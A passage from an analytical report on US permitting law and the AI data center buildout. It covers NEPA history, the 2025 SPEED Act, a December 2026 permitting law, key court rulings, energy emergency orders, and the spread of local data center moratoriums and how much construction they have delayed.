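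NEPA had delayed the pipeline for about 43 months by then, and the delay had some value. The companies first planned to bury most of the line, although hot oil would have thawed the frozen ground around it. They ended up raising about half of it on supports. Congress stopped opponents from challenging the environmental study only after the government had finished it.

Six years later Congress considered doing the same for projects that nobody had named. The Iranian revolution had reduced oil supplies, and drivers were waiting in line for gasoline. In July 1979 President Carter proposed an Energy Mobilization Board, which would choose important energy projects, set deadlines for the federal, state and local agencies reviewing them, and make the decision itself if an agency was late. The Senate passed a version in October by 68 to 25, and the House passed a stronger one in November by 299 to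 107. The compromise bill included a way to waive federal laws that impeded a project. On June 27, 1980, the House voted 232 to 131 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it.

Two groups that rarely agreed had joined forces. Environmentalists feared for the clean air and water laws of the previous decade, while many Republicans and western members disliked a federal board that could overrule states, especially on water. It was also an election year, and Republicans had little reason to give Carter a victory. Congress was still concerned about energy. Three days after the vote, Carter signed a separate act that made about $20 billion available for synthetic fuels.

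In 1973 members of Congress knew the route of the one pipeline they were exempting, and Alaska's own senators wanted it. In 1980 any member could imagine the proposed Energy Mobilization Board forcing an unwanted refinery on their state. A bill to approve one AI campus on federal land, in a state that wanted it, would resemble the pipeline bill, but a bill letting the federal government approve data centers anywhere would unite the same opponents as the board did.

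### The border waiver

Congress has once granted a power close to the one it denied the board, but only for border barriers. A 1996 law let the government waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act to build them. The REAL ID Act of 2005 let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" when the Secretary alone decides that doing so is necessary to build quickly. Opponents can sue only on constitutional grounds and must file within 60 days. If they lose, they can appeal only to the Supreme Court, which can decline to hear the case.

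In April 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff used the power to waive more than 30 laws along about 470 miles of border, and in June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge. Presidents of both parties have used the power since. In October 2023 the Biden administration waived 26 federal laws to build barriers in Starr County, Texas, although Biden had campaigned against building more wall. Officials do not have to declare an emergency first, and the power has no end date.

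The way the waiver passed suggests that Congress may not reliably protect permitting law. The House approved it in February 2005 by 261 to 161 as part of an immigration bill. Leaders then attached that bill to $82 billion in spending, mostly for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Senate passed the package 100 to 0 without a separate vote on the waiver. Congress could pass a waiver for AI data centers the same way, by attaching it to a defense budget that few legislators would be willing to reject.

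Homeland Security would still have to pay for private land, and buying it from owners in Texas has often been slow.

### The SPEED Act and the wind farms

The House began the latest attempt to change NEPA with the SPEED Act, a bill from Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat. It would have cut the time for suing over a NEPA review from as much as six years to 150 days and allowed only people who had submitted substantive comments to sue. Agencies would have had to study fewer kinds of effects. The bill would also have barred a judge who found a review inadequate from immediately canceling the approval or halting construction, Heatmap reported. The House passed it on December 18, 2025, by 221 to 196, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025).

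Some supporters made the race argument. Harriet Hageman of Wyoming told the House that other nations were "rushing to win the AI race" while America was "stuck in the 20th century," according to the Congressional Record (2025). Others talked about electricity bills, housing, water systems and rural jobs. Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, objected that large projects with federal loans or grants could avoid review altogether. He reminded members that highways through poor neighborhoods were one reason Congress had passed NEPA.

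The bill stalled in the Senate over wind and solar power. It needed 60 votes, including some from Democrats, who doubted that the administration would apply faster procedures to energy it disliked. The House bill had originally limited the government's ability to revoke approvals. Some Republicans objected to protecting offshore wind, and a procedural vote passed by only 215 to 209. To win over the holdouts, Westerman let the administration keep revoking wind and solar permits until the bill became law. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, then withdrew its support, according to the Washington Examiner's *Permitting reform stalled in the Senate* (2026).

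Days after the House vote, the administration halted the five offshore wind projects. Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, two Democratic senators whose agreement the bill needed, refused to negotiate until the White House gave them commitments, and talks resumed only in March. One lobbyist thought 70 to 75 senators would support a bill the two men endorsed. Politicians in both parties wanted faster permits and had heard that an AI race depended on them, but they let the talks stop for months over wind farms.

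### Bills written for AI

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, tried a narrower approach with the Protect American AI Act. A draft from the House Judiciary Committee (2026) covered data centers and related infrastructure. If a court found that an agency had violated NEPA, the Clean Air Act or certain other environmental laws in approving such a project, the court could not cancel the permit and could only send the matter back for the agency to fix.

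The committee put off its vote on March 26, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026). In *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, the environmental law group Earthjustice credits the delay to a coalition it organized. An advocacy group has reason to exaggerate its influence, but the bill was easy to oppose because it helped only data centers, which most people did not want nearby that year.

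Congress had already rejected a broader AI measure. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year limit on state AI laws that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

People still dispute whether the limit would have covered data centers. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from the liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, argues that it would have. The text defined an AI system to include any "hardware, tool, or utility" that runs partly on AI. It also exempted state laws that made zoning, permitting and routing easier for AI, terms the group thinks make sense only for buildings. The National Conference of State Legislatures had warned in May 2025 that the limit would override state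 authority over the siting and operation of data centers.

But the text never mentioned data centers, and it exempted laws that treat AI like everything else. Saline's zoning decision was about turning farmland into an industrial site, and the township could have made the same decision about a warehouse, so a court would probably have let it stand. A county ban that named AI data centers would have been more likely to be struck down. The argument about zoning and routing is also weak, since the drafters may have meant licenses and routes for self-driving vehicles. The limit would probably have applied to some of the newer rules aimed at data centers, but not to most ordinary land-use law.

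By 2026 several House members who had voted for the limit were campaigning for local control. Tom Barrett of Michigan said in an advertisement that "you should decide on data centers, not Washington." Center for American Progress Action presented this evidence to embarrass these Republicans, but the evidence also shows how unattractive federal preemption of local data center rules had become, even to members who had voted for something like it.

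### The permitting law of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Whitehouse and Heinrich had introduced it on September 30 with two Republicans, Mike Lee and Shelley Moore Capito. It passed the Senate 62 to 33 on November 19 and the House 249 to 176 on December 1. Federal permits for data centers now depend on it, as do permits for pipelines, power lines, highways and much else.

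Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main changes:

| Subject | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| If the court finds a flaw | It could cancel the approval or halt construction | The agency corrects the review while building continues |
| Who can sue | Anyone claiming injury | People who raised the issue in a public comment and allege direct harm |
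| Nationwide wetlands permits | Five-year terms | Ten-year terms |
| State refusal to certify water quality | States had broad grounds | States need clear and convincing evidence |

A court also can't halt a project at the start of a case just because the agency may have violated NEPA. This limit matters more to opponents than the filing deadline. A typical data center takes about 18 months to build, so it would be about a quarter finished if opponents sued on the last permitted day. By the time a judge ruled, it could be running, and the agency would be correcting its study of a data center that was already built.

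How much time developers will save is harder to estimate. Joule Post cites research by Resources for the Future, a think tank, on energy projects that needed full impact statements. Opponents took nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects to court. Those projects took 53 months to begin operating, against 38 for the others. The 15-month gap probably overstates the effect of lawsuits, because people tend to sue over projects that were already difficult. A second study, by the Breakthrough Institute, found that agencies won 71% of appeals over energy projects. If opponents sue over a third to a half of projects and win 29% of the time, they defeat

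0.33 × 0.29 ≈ 10% to 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 15%

of them in court. The two studies cover different projects, so this is rough. It suggests that most of the delay came from waiting for a ruling and from lenders' fear of one. The new law reduces both.

The law would have changed little at Saline, where the main approvals were not federal. It matters more for campuses on federal land or in protected wetlands, and for the pipelines that supply them. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee's bill* (2026) predicted that the law would speed up data centers in Utah, where the federal government owns most of the land, and make them harder for residents to fight.

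### Did the AI race pass the law?

The push for this law began before most politicians were thinking about AI. In 2022, Senator Joe Manchin demanded permitting reform in exchange for supporting a climate and energy law (Heatmap, *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law*, 2026). Labor unions endorsed the new law, and many Democrats wanted the power lines it would make easier to build. The White House's announcement, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026), began with "faster permits, lower costs and more American jobs."

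During the debate, mostly opponents brought up data centers. Earthjustice warned that the bill would speed up a "dirty" data center buildout. Within hours of the bill's release, environmental groups had planned to link it to data centers in their messages, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap described. Supporters answered that the bill penalized data centers. As introduced, it aimed to make them pay for every cost they impose on the grid, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Heatmap concluded that the bill helped data centers, but with conditions, and Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called it a major boost to the AI boom.

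Some senators gave data centers as a reason for voting no. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said the bill favored data centers at farmers' expense, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wanted more local input on them, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026). Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada objected instead that changes to historic preservation law weakened the rights of Native American tribes. Heatmap's reporting suggests that tribes won more changes to the bill than environmental groups did.

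Baumgartner's AI bill and the broader bill both barred judges from canceling an approval because of a flawed environmental review. Baumgartner's bill did not get a committee vote in March, while the broader bill became law nine months later. Legislators were willing to limit judges' power for everyone's projects, as part of a bargain over energy prices and power lines, but not for those of AI companies alone. The law is therefore poor evidence of race pressure, although it has weakened NEPA more than any of the orders that invoked the race.

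NRDC's *What's in the Permitting Bill?* (2026) called the bill the most significant weakening of federal environmental laws since Congress wrote them, and criticized the Senate for passing it without a hearing. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* reported that House Democratic leaders said it "eliminates judicial review." That claim goes too far, since opponents can still sue, though they have mostly lost the ability to stop construction by winning.

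### Steel mills in wartime

A president who does not want to wait for Congress may try to act alone, as Harry Truman did during the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, hours before steelworkers were due to strike, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. His lawyers argued that a shutdown would endanger the soldiers in Korea.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to order a seizure had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that the president's power to command the armed forces did not include taking private property to keep factories running. Two statutes did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents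 seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

Judges now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. The workers went on strike for 53 days after the ruling, while the war continued.

A president therefore can't cancel a state's air permit rules by declaring that China is about to win the AI race. Congress used the Clean Air Act to give states a large role in issuing those permits, so a president who tried this would be in Jackson's weakest position. He would be in the strongest position if he used the Defense Production Act to move a data center ahead in the queue for turbines and met the act's conditions.

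The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after it began. That was fast for a court, and he lost the mills immediately. A president who unlawfully waived a construction permit might gain more from a similar delay, because two months of construction would be difficult to undo.

### Sonar off California

A military claim has more influence when the government already has the power to do something and is asking a court not to interrupt it. In 2007 the Navy was training crews off Southern California to find quiet submarines with sonar. Environmental groups led by NRDC said the noise injured whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should have written a full impact statement instead of a shorter assessment. A federal judge let the training continue under restrictions, including a requirement that crews turn off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came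 within 2,200 yards.

The White House tried to get around the order. President Bush exempted the exercises from a coastal protection law, and CEQ found "emergency circumstances" that allowed the Navy to follow a different procedure under NEPA. The lower courts kept the restrictions anyway.

In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy had contested. It held that anyone asking a court to halt something before a full trial must show that serious harm is likely, not merely possible. Relying on sworn statements from senior officers about the restrictions' effects, it also found that the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed the possible harm to the animals. Chief Justice John Roberts added that "military interests do not always trump other considerations." The Court did not decide whether the Navy had violated NEPA or whether an emergency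 had existed.

The ruling helps an AI project most if the armed forces need it and an officer can explain why. A general could tell a judge that halting a particular data center would leave a weapons program without computing power. A company that says its next model must arrive before a Chinese one has a weaker case, because its profits depend on the same schedule. Judges can be skeptical even of the government, and when officials cited national security to halt the five wind farms, courts let all five resume.

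*Winter* matters less in NEPA cases under the new permitting law, because judges can no longer halt a project early over NEPA alone, but it still matters in cases under other environmental laws. If neighbors ask a court, as xAI's opponents have, to shut down gas turbines that lack an air permit, the judge has to weigh the harm to their lungs against the need for the power.

### A railway in Utah

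In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom under NEPA without any claim of urgency. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved it after preparing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court canceled the approval because the board had not adequately studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil in other states.

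The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8 to 0. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of the justices that judges must defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and how deeply. An agency need not examine the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate. An inadequate study is not enough reason to cancel an approval unless a better study might have led the agency to reject the project.

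CEQ's September 2025 advice to study only the action under review is consistent with this ruling. An agency approving a data center's wetlands permit can presumably ignore what the AI trained in the building might do, so NEPA is unlikely to be a good way to force the government to study AI risks. In the debate on the SPEED Act, Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the ruling let agencies leave out downstream effects and that the bill would forbid agencies to consider them. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress* (2026) traces some of the bill's ideas to the ruling.

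This helps developers more than *Winter* does, because it applies to every NEPA case and nobody has to prove that a race exists. The railway was a local project with no military purpose.

### The energy emergency in court

Trump's energy emergency of January 2025 tests whether a president can gain an emergency power by describing ordinary conditions as an emergency. Congress can end a declared emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to end this one.

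The Interior Department then announced that it would finish environmental assessments in about 14 days and full impact statements in about 28, and the Army Corps of Engineers began to fast-track some energy projects as emergencies. In May 2025 the state of Washington and 14 others sued. They argued that the country had no energy emergency, since it was producing more energy than ever, and that agencies had written their emergency procedures for events such as floods and oil spills. The Corps' rules limit emergencies to situations that involve an unacceptable danger to life, a significant loss of property, or an immediate and unforeseen economic hardship.

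Another set of lawsuits concerns a 1935 law that lets the energy secretary order power plants to run in a war or a shortage. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last only 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. On May 23, 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Secretary Wright ordered it to stay open. He soon did the same for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. By November he had issued three orders in a row for Campbell. Environmental groups and Dana Nessel, the Michigan attorney general who later fought the Saline power contracts, challenged the Campbell order in a federal appeals court, arguing that a forecast of rising demand is not an emergency.

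The government has a stronger legal position here than Truman had, because Congress granted these powers. The states argue that Congress attached a condition the government has not met. If judges accept a forecast as an emergency, the growth of data centers could justify renewing such orders for years. But the 1935 law covers only the supply of electricity. Even if the government wins every case, the secretary can't use it to approve a new data center campus, rezone a farm or waive a wetlands permit.

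### When a claim of urgency is enough

Judges have considered urgency when deciding whether work must stop during a lawsuit, but they have been much less willing to let it change who holds a power. The Navy already had authority to train at sea and only needed some restrictions lifted, much like a federal agency that wants to keep building while a case continues. Truman lacked the authority he needed and could not gain it because of a war. A president who wants to overrule a county or a state regulator would face the same problem.

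Congress can pass a statute in much less time than it takes to build a data center. It finished the pipeline exemption about a month after the oil embargo began, and the new permitting law took 64 days from introduction to signature. Legislators had already spent years on both subjects, so an AI waiver written from scratch might take longer. A president could shorten the wait by getting the waiver attached to a spending bill, as supporters of the border waiver did, or by relying on an old emergency statute that seemed to apply.

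The more serious obstacle is finding a majority, which in the past has been easier for projects whose location everyone knew. If leaders believed that a few enormous campuses would decide the race, Congress could probably exempt those campuses from federal review within months, especially on federal land in states that wanted them. In principle, Congress could also override the local veto everywhere, because data centers are part of interstate commerce. But members would then have to vote for a power that could be used against their own districts, and too few were willing to do that during the gasoline lines of 1979 or when they were warned about China in 2025.

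## Do states and local governments give way?

Congress left most local vetoes in place in 2026, so race pressure could remove them only if states and local governments gave them up or overruled one another. Local governments instead passed 173 data center moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026). Their monthly series, which begins in January 2023, shows very few moratoriums in any month before 2026.

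### What the counts include

Published totals of moratoriums for 2026 range from 69 to more than 600, mainly because people counted different things. The lowest comes from Interconnected Capital, which the Miami Herald describes as a technology hedge fund. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* cited the firm in May. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, had already found 222 moratoriums by April, but that total includes local freezes on solar farms, wind turbines, batteries and cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers. Davis and Olson used his later data on data centers for their series.

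Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) describes a list from the National League of Cities, which represents local governments. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* cites totals from two news organizations, The Information and Heatmap. The broadest count is in Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026), written for GatherGov, which sells alerts about local government meetings. Adhikari used an AI model to sort meeting records by how far each government had gone.

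| Who counted | Month in 2026 | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | 222 moratoriums | Several industries; 148 in force |
| Interconnected Capital | May | 69 jurisdictions | 50 active pauses, 4 permanent bans, and others at different stages |
| National League of Cities | August | 76 local governments | Failed attempts as well as successes |
| The Information | August | More than 500 jurisdictions | Bans and lesser restrictions |
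| Heatmap | August | More than 530 local laws | Restrictive laws in 42 states |
| GatherGov | September | 632 jurisdictions | Any formal step; 295 had adopted or extended a moratorium |

Adhikari's count of 632 governments includes some that had only asked their staff to study a moratorium. The 295 that had adopted or extended one are about 3% of the more than 9,000 cities and counties GatherGov follows. The National League of Cities' list is incomplete, since researchers at Georgia Tech found almost 40 moratoriums in Georgia alone. The August totals above 500 include rules on noise, water and distance from homes, which developers can often satisfy by changing their designs.

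In October, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported that nearly 500 places had passed a pause or a ban. The true autumn figure is therefore probably between 300 and 500.

### Whether local pauses last

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most of the moratoriums are pauses that give officials time to write development standards. They usually run for 6 to 18 months. Some end as planned, as in Social Circle, Georgia, which let its moratorium lapse once it had passed data center rules. Others last longer than first planned. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day pause in July 2025 and has extended it to March 2027.

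A moratorium is easier to defend in court than a refusal. Bommarito explains that judges generally uphold a moratorium if a reasonable legislature could have thought it served a planning purpose. This may be why moratoriums became popular in Michigan, where Saline's refusal lasted only weeks. By April, 34 communities there had imposed moratoriums on data centers.

State law in Virginia and Pennsylvania bars local moratoriums altogether. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully freeze applications, so it required new data centers to apply for special approval, a slower way to regain some control.

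Many local governments also wrote their moratoriums badly. Of 348 texts Bommarito analyzed, 59% did not define the use they were stopping and 77% had no exemptions. Such gaps help developers who sue. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million, and Olive Branch, Mississippi, reversed its own almost immediately after a lawsuit. These governments gave way to the threat of damages under ordinary property law, much as Saline did, and no foreign rival was involved.

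Adhikari found 25 places that had extended a moratorium in 2026, 5 that had repealed one and 3 that had let one expire. It is too early to tell whether places will keep their moratoriums, though these counts suggest they will. A one-year moratorium that began in June 2026 does not end until June 2027, and officials who have written their new rules by then may be willing to let it expire.

A few places have made reversal harder. In June 2026, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban that only another public vote can undo. The city council had sent the question to voters partly because a ballot measure is harder to challenge in court than a council vote.

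### Refusals that spread

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2021 about whether places refuse independently of one another. The moratoriums of 2026 are good evidence that they often don't. Records from 88 of the 1,030 places where GatherGov found discussion of a moratorium directly cite another government's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. That is only about 9%, but officials can copy a neighbor without saying so in a meeting.

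Some local governments acted before any developer had approached them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples:

- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota.
- Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centers for six months after developers approached neighboring towns.
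- Independence County, Arkansas, had no specific proposal but adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

Local refusals can spread, which weakens the domestic version of the haven argument, that a refusal in one place sends the project to another. An industry source told S&P Global that broad moratoriums can push developers toward places with more predictable rules. But when a developer moves to the next county, the county beyond it may start refusing projects too. Hillsboro, a suburb of Portland and a technology hub, became the first place in Oregon to approve a moratorium, and others in the state now have a local example to follow.

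### Maine and New York

At least 14 state legislatures considered data center moratoriums in 2026, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026). Maine's was the first to pass one, on April 14, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later.

If Mills had signed the bill, Maine would have had the strictest law in the country, but the law would have delayed almost no computing. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of data centers in the whole state, about a third of 1% of the Saline campus's capacity.

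New York went further on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order pauses environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes rules to protect residents, the grid and the environment (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). By late September the state had released guidelines for developers, and the pause was still in effect.

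New York is not a leading data center state, but Davis and Olson report an estimate that the order has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Knuhtsen and colleagues' analysis.

### Texas before and after the election

A pause in Texas could matter far more, because the state has one of the country's largest concentrations of planned data centers. Governor Greg Abbott signed a 20-year tax break for them in 2015, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." Rural communities then turned against the projects while he was running for reelection. On June 30, 2026, he called for banning AI data centers from rural neighborhoods and ending the tax break.

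In August Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for new grid connections until regulators had completed an audit. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, dismissed this as "all hat and no cattle." On September 21 Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air permits and some construction permits, to approve no data centers until the reviews were done. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

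The commission's automated system kept approving construction for about a month despite the order, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). After two advocacy groups noticed, the commission suspended 17 approvals and required paper applications.

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause "a scam" that he would probably lift right after the election. She won on November 3 after promising her own moratorium, which would last until the legislature passed protections for residents. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the commission that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and by November 16 the commission was issuing permits again. The permit pause had lasted 53 days. The grid operator had heard from 433 of 465 projects but did not plan to publish its findings until December 10.

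One of the first approvals went to a 35-turbine gas plant that will supply about 750 megawatts to a $24 billion SpaceX data center in the Rio Grande Valley.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and can replace Abbott's orders that day. Her moratorium would apply to "any new permits," so developers have 64 days from November 16 to get permits that the moratorium might not cover. New laws would generally not take effect until September 2027. Since the election she has tried to reassure businesses, telling CNN that she does not hate data centers but hates how they take advantage of Texas. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's late permits would make a quick deal between her and developers less likely, because other Democrats would press her to be firm.

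Abbott introduced the pause when he needed rural votes and dropped it when he no longer did. Neither Mesa nor Hawking reports that he mentioned China when he ended it. An election seems to explain both decisions, which fits the argument that officials who answer to voters have reason to obstruct data centers, whatever national leaders want. The reversal also shows how weak a pause can be if a single official can end it with a letter.

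The result is poor evidence that Abbott lost because of data centers, since both candidates had promised to restrain them. Direct votes elsewhere showed clearer opposition. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the outcomes of 40 of the measures favored restrictions or opposed development. Georgia also elected a governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had campaigned for a statewide pause.

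### How much construction the opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch, which sells research on the political risks of data center projects, counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. It counted 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that projects worth $64 billion were halted in the third quarter.

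SemiAnalysis reached a much less dramatic conclusion in October. The firm individually examined projects totaling about 21 gigawatts in areas with moratoriums and expected delays to only three, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts. It expected the other projects to avoid delay because the moratorium did not cover the site, did not affect the permit the developer still needed, or came at the wrong time to matter. The analysis excluded the permit pause in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares the 2.3 gigawatts with the 38 gigawatts that the firm expected to open in 2027. Two weeks later, Davis and Olson quoted the firm as saying that the industry might add more than 50 gigawatts that year. The two forecasts may cover different sets of projects, but the delayed capacity is small compared with either.

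These findings differ so much partly because they answer different questions:

| | Data Center Watch | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Local opposition of any kind | Moratoriums |
| Projects | Includes proposals that may never have been built | Projects that the firm considers likely to be built |
| Outcome | Blocked or delayed | Likely to be delayed |
| Unit | Dollars of announced investment | Gigawatts of capacity |
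| What it sells | Reports on political risk | Forecasts of construction |

If a developer with no customer and no equipment on order asks a county to rezone a farm for a data center, then withdraws when residents object, Data Center Watch could count this as a blocked project worth a billion dollars. SemiAnalysis would not, because it would never have expected the data center to open.

The dollar figures also change as people repeat them. A headline that Adhikari cites described the first-quarter projects as "successfully blocked," although the count included delays. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports at least $260 billion of cancellations accompanied by local opposition in 2026. If that total comes from the three quarterly figures above, which add up to $262 billion, it counts every delay as a cancellation. Opposition can also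 accompany a cancellation without causing it.

A rough conversion helps to compare the two sets of figures. The SpaceX project costs about $32 billion per gigawatt and Project Jupiter, at $165 billion for 2.5 gigawatts, about $66 billion. At those prices, the $198 billion of projects from the first two quarters would amount to

198 ÷ 66 = 3 gigawatts to 198 ÷ 32 ≈ 6 gigawatts.

The amount would be larger if many of the announced values covered only the buildings and not the chips inside them. Even so, local opposition appears to have affected more capacity than moratoriums alone, as we should expect. For example, permits, a missing pipeline and organized opposition, rather than a moratorium, have delayed Project Jupiter. Its 2.5 gigawatts exceed the total capacity that SemiAnalysis expects moratoriums to delay.

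Both organizations have commercial reasons to reach their conclusions. A company that sells reports on political risk benefits when the risk looks large. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to technology companies and investors, who would lose money if it ignored real delays, but it had also spent months telling them that fears about delays were exaggerated. Its method is better for estimating how much computing the country will have, because its analysts check filings and satellite images for each site. But its October figure leaves out Texas, where the effect might have been largest.

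Heatmap's data suggest that opponents often win once they organize. By August, Heatmap had counted more than 50 data center cancellations in 2026, over twice the pace of 2025. Developers had abandoned about 71% of contested proposals in Michigan and 56% in Indiana. These percentages exclude projects that nobody fought, and a developer who gives up in one county may build in another. Still, the developer's win in Saline was unusual for a contested project in Michigan.

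Other obstacles are probably delaying more capacity than local governments are. The Next Web cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 will arrive on time, with materials, transformers, chips and labor in short supply.

### Why 2027 is too early a test

Most data centers that will open in 2027 had their main permits before the summer of 2026. Data centers usually open 18 to 24 months after getting their permits, so a site that a moratorium blocked from getting one in June 2026 would otherwise have opened between December 2027 and June 2028. Even the strictest moratoriums could therefore hardly have reduced the capacity opening in 2027.

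The investment bank Nomura therefore considers projects planned for 2028 more exposed to regulatory risk. EconoTimes likewise reports that most projects aimed at 2027 are already progressing, while those planned for 2028 or later face greater regulatory risk. It identifies Texas and Georgia as high-risk states, and voters in both had just elected governors who promised a pause.

The moratoriums may have delayed little so far, as SemiAnalysis says, but local opposition could still become a serious constraint in 2028. How serious it becomes depends on whether governments replace their pauses with rules that developers can meet. An industry source quoted in CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* said that even a temporary moratorium "might as well be a ban" because developers care so much about speed. That is plausible for a single site, but a developer planning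 for 2028 has time to wait out a six-month pause or look elsewhere.

### Whether the race argument moves local decisions

The Trump administration has said that building faster is essential to staying ahead of rivals such as China. Its clearest confrontation with a state was over New York's moratorium, which Governor Hochul kept after Trump demanded that she reverse it. In August Trump appealed to mayors and governors more generally, but more to their local self-interest than to the race. He said of a big data center, "I would absolutely want it," and added that many have a beautiful design.

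Trump has also used the rivalry with China to discredit opponents. In September he called opposition to data centers a "China PR thing," which experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact was an exaggeration. His claim seems unlikely to change the minds of residents worried about their water supply.

The meeting records suggest that local officials were mostly thinking about local problems rather than the AI race. Adhikari found that water was the most common reason for a moratorium, followed by strain on the grid, noise and pollution from diesel generators. A council can act on these problems but has little influence over who leads in AI. A developer can address them with a quieter cooling system or its own power supply, but not by talking about competition with China.

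Judging by polls, politicians have little reason to think the race argument would help them. In a Gallup survey in March, about 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. In November, 56% of voters said in an NBC exit poll that these issues had weighed heavily in their vote for Congress, Mesa reports. A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, published in October, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Telling people who think AI is moving too fast that a data center will speed AI up may give them a reason to oppose the data center.

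Officials in Box Elder County, Utah, and in West Virginia cited national security or competition with China when they sided with data centers, but economic benefits could explain both decisions. Stronger evidence would be a local government that refused a project, then changed its mind after hearing about the AI race, without receiving money or being sued in between. The local reversals described above had other explanations, mostly lawsuits.

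### Which view the local record favors

Local refusals multiplied as federal officials talked more about the AI race. If race pressure generally weakened local barriers, refusals should have become rarer, or states should have overridden them. Some states, including West Virginia, have moved against refusals, and Texas legislators have tried to limit city bans in industrial zones. Pennsylvania bars local moratoriums. But it also made local consent a condition of state permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

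The record best fits the intermediate view, that the outcome depends on which government controls the permit. Federal reviews became easier while local pauses spread. If legal friction had survived generally, federal reviews would not have eased. This view also predicts a shift toward federal land, and there are small signs of one. In the Fairbanks area of Alaska, residents who wanted a moratorium complained about a federal lease for an AI data center near their homes. Local zoning may have little power over that site.

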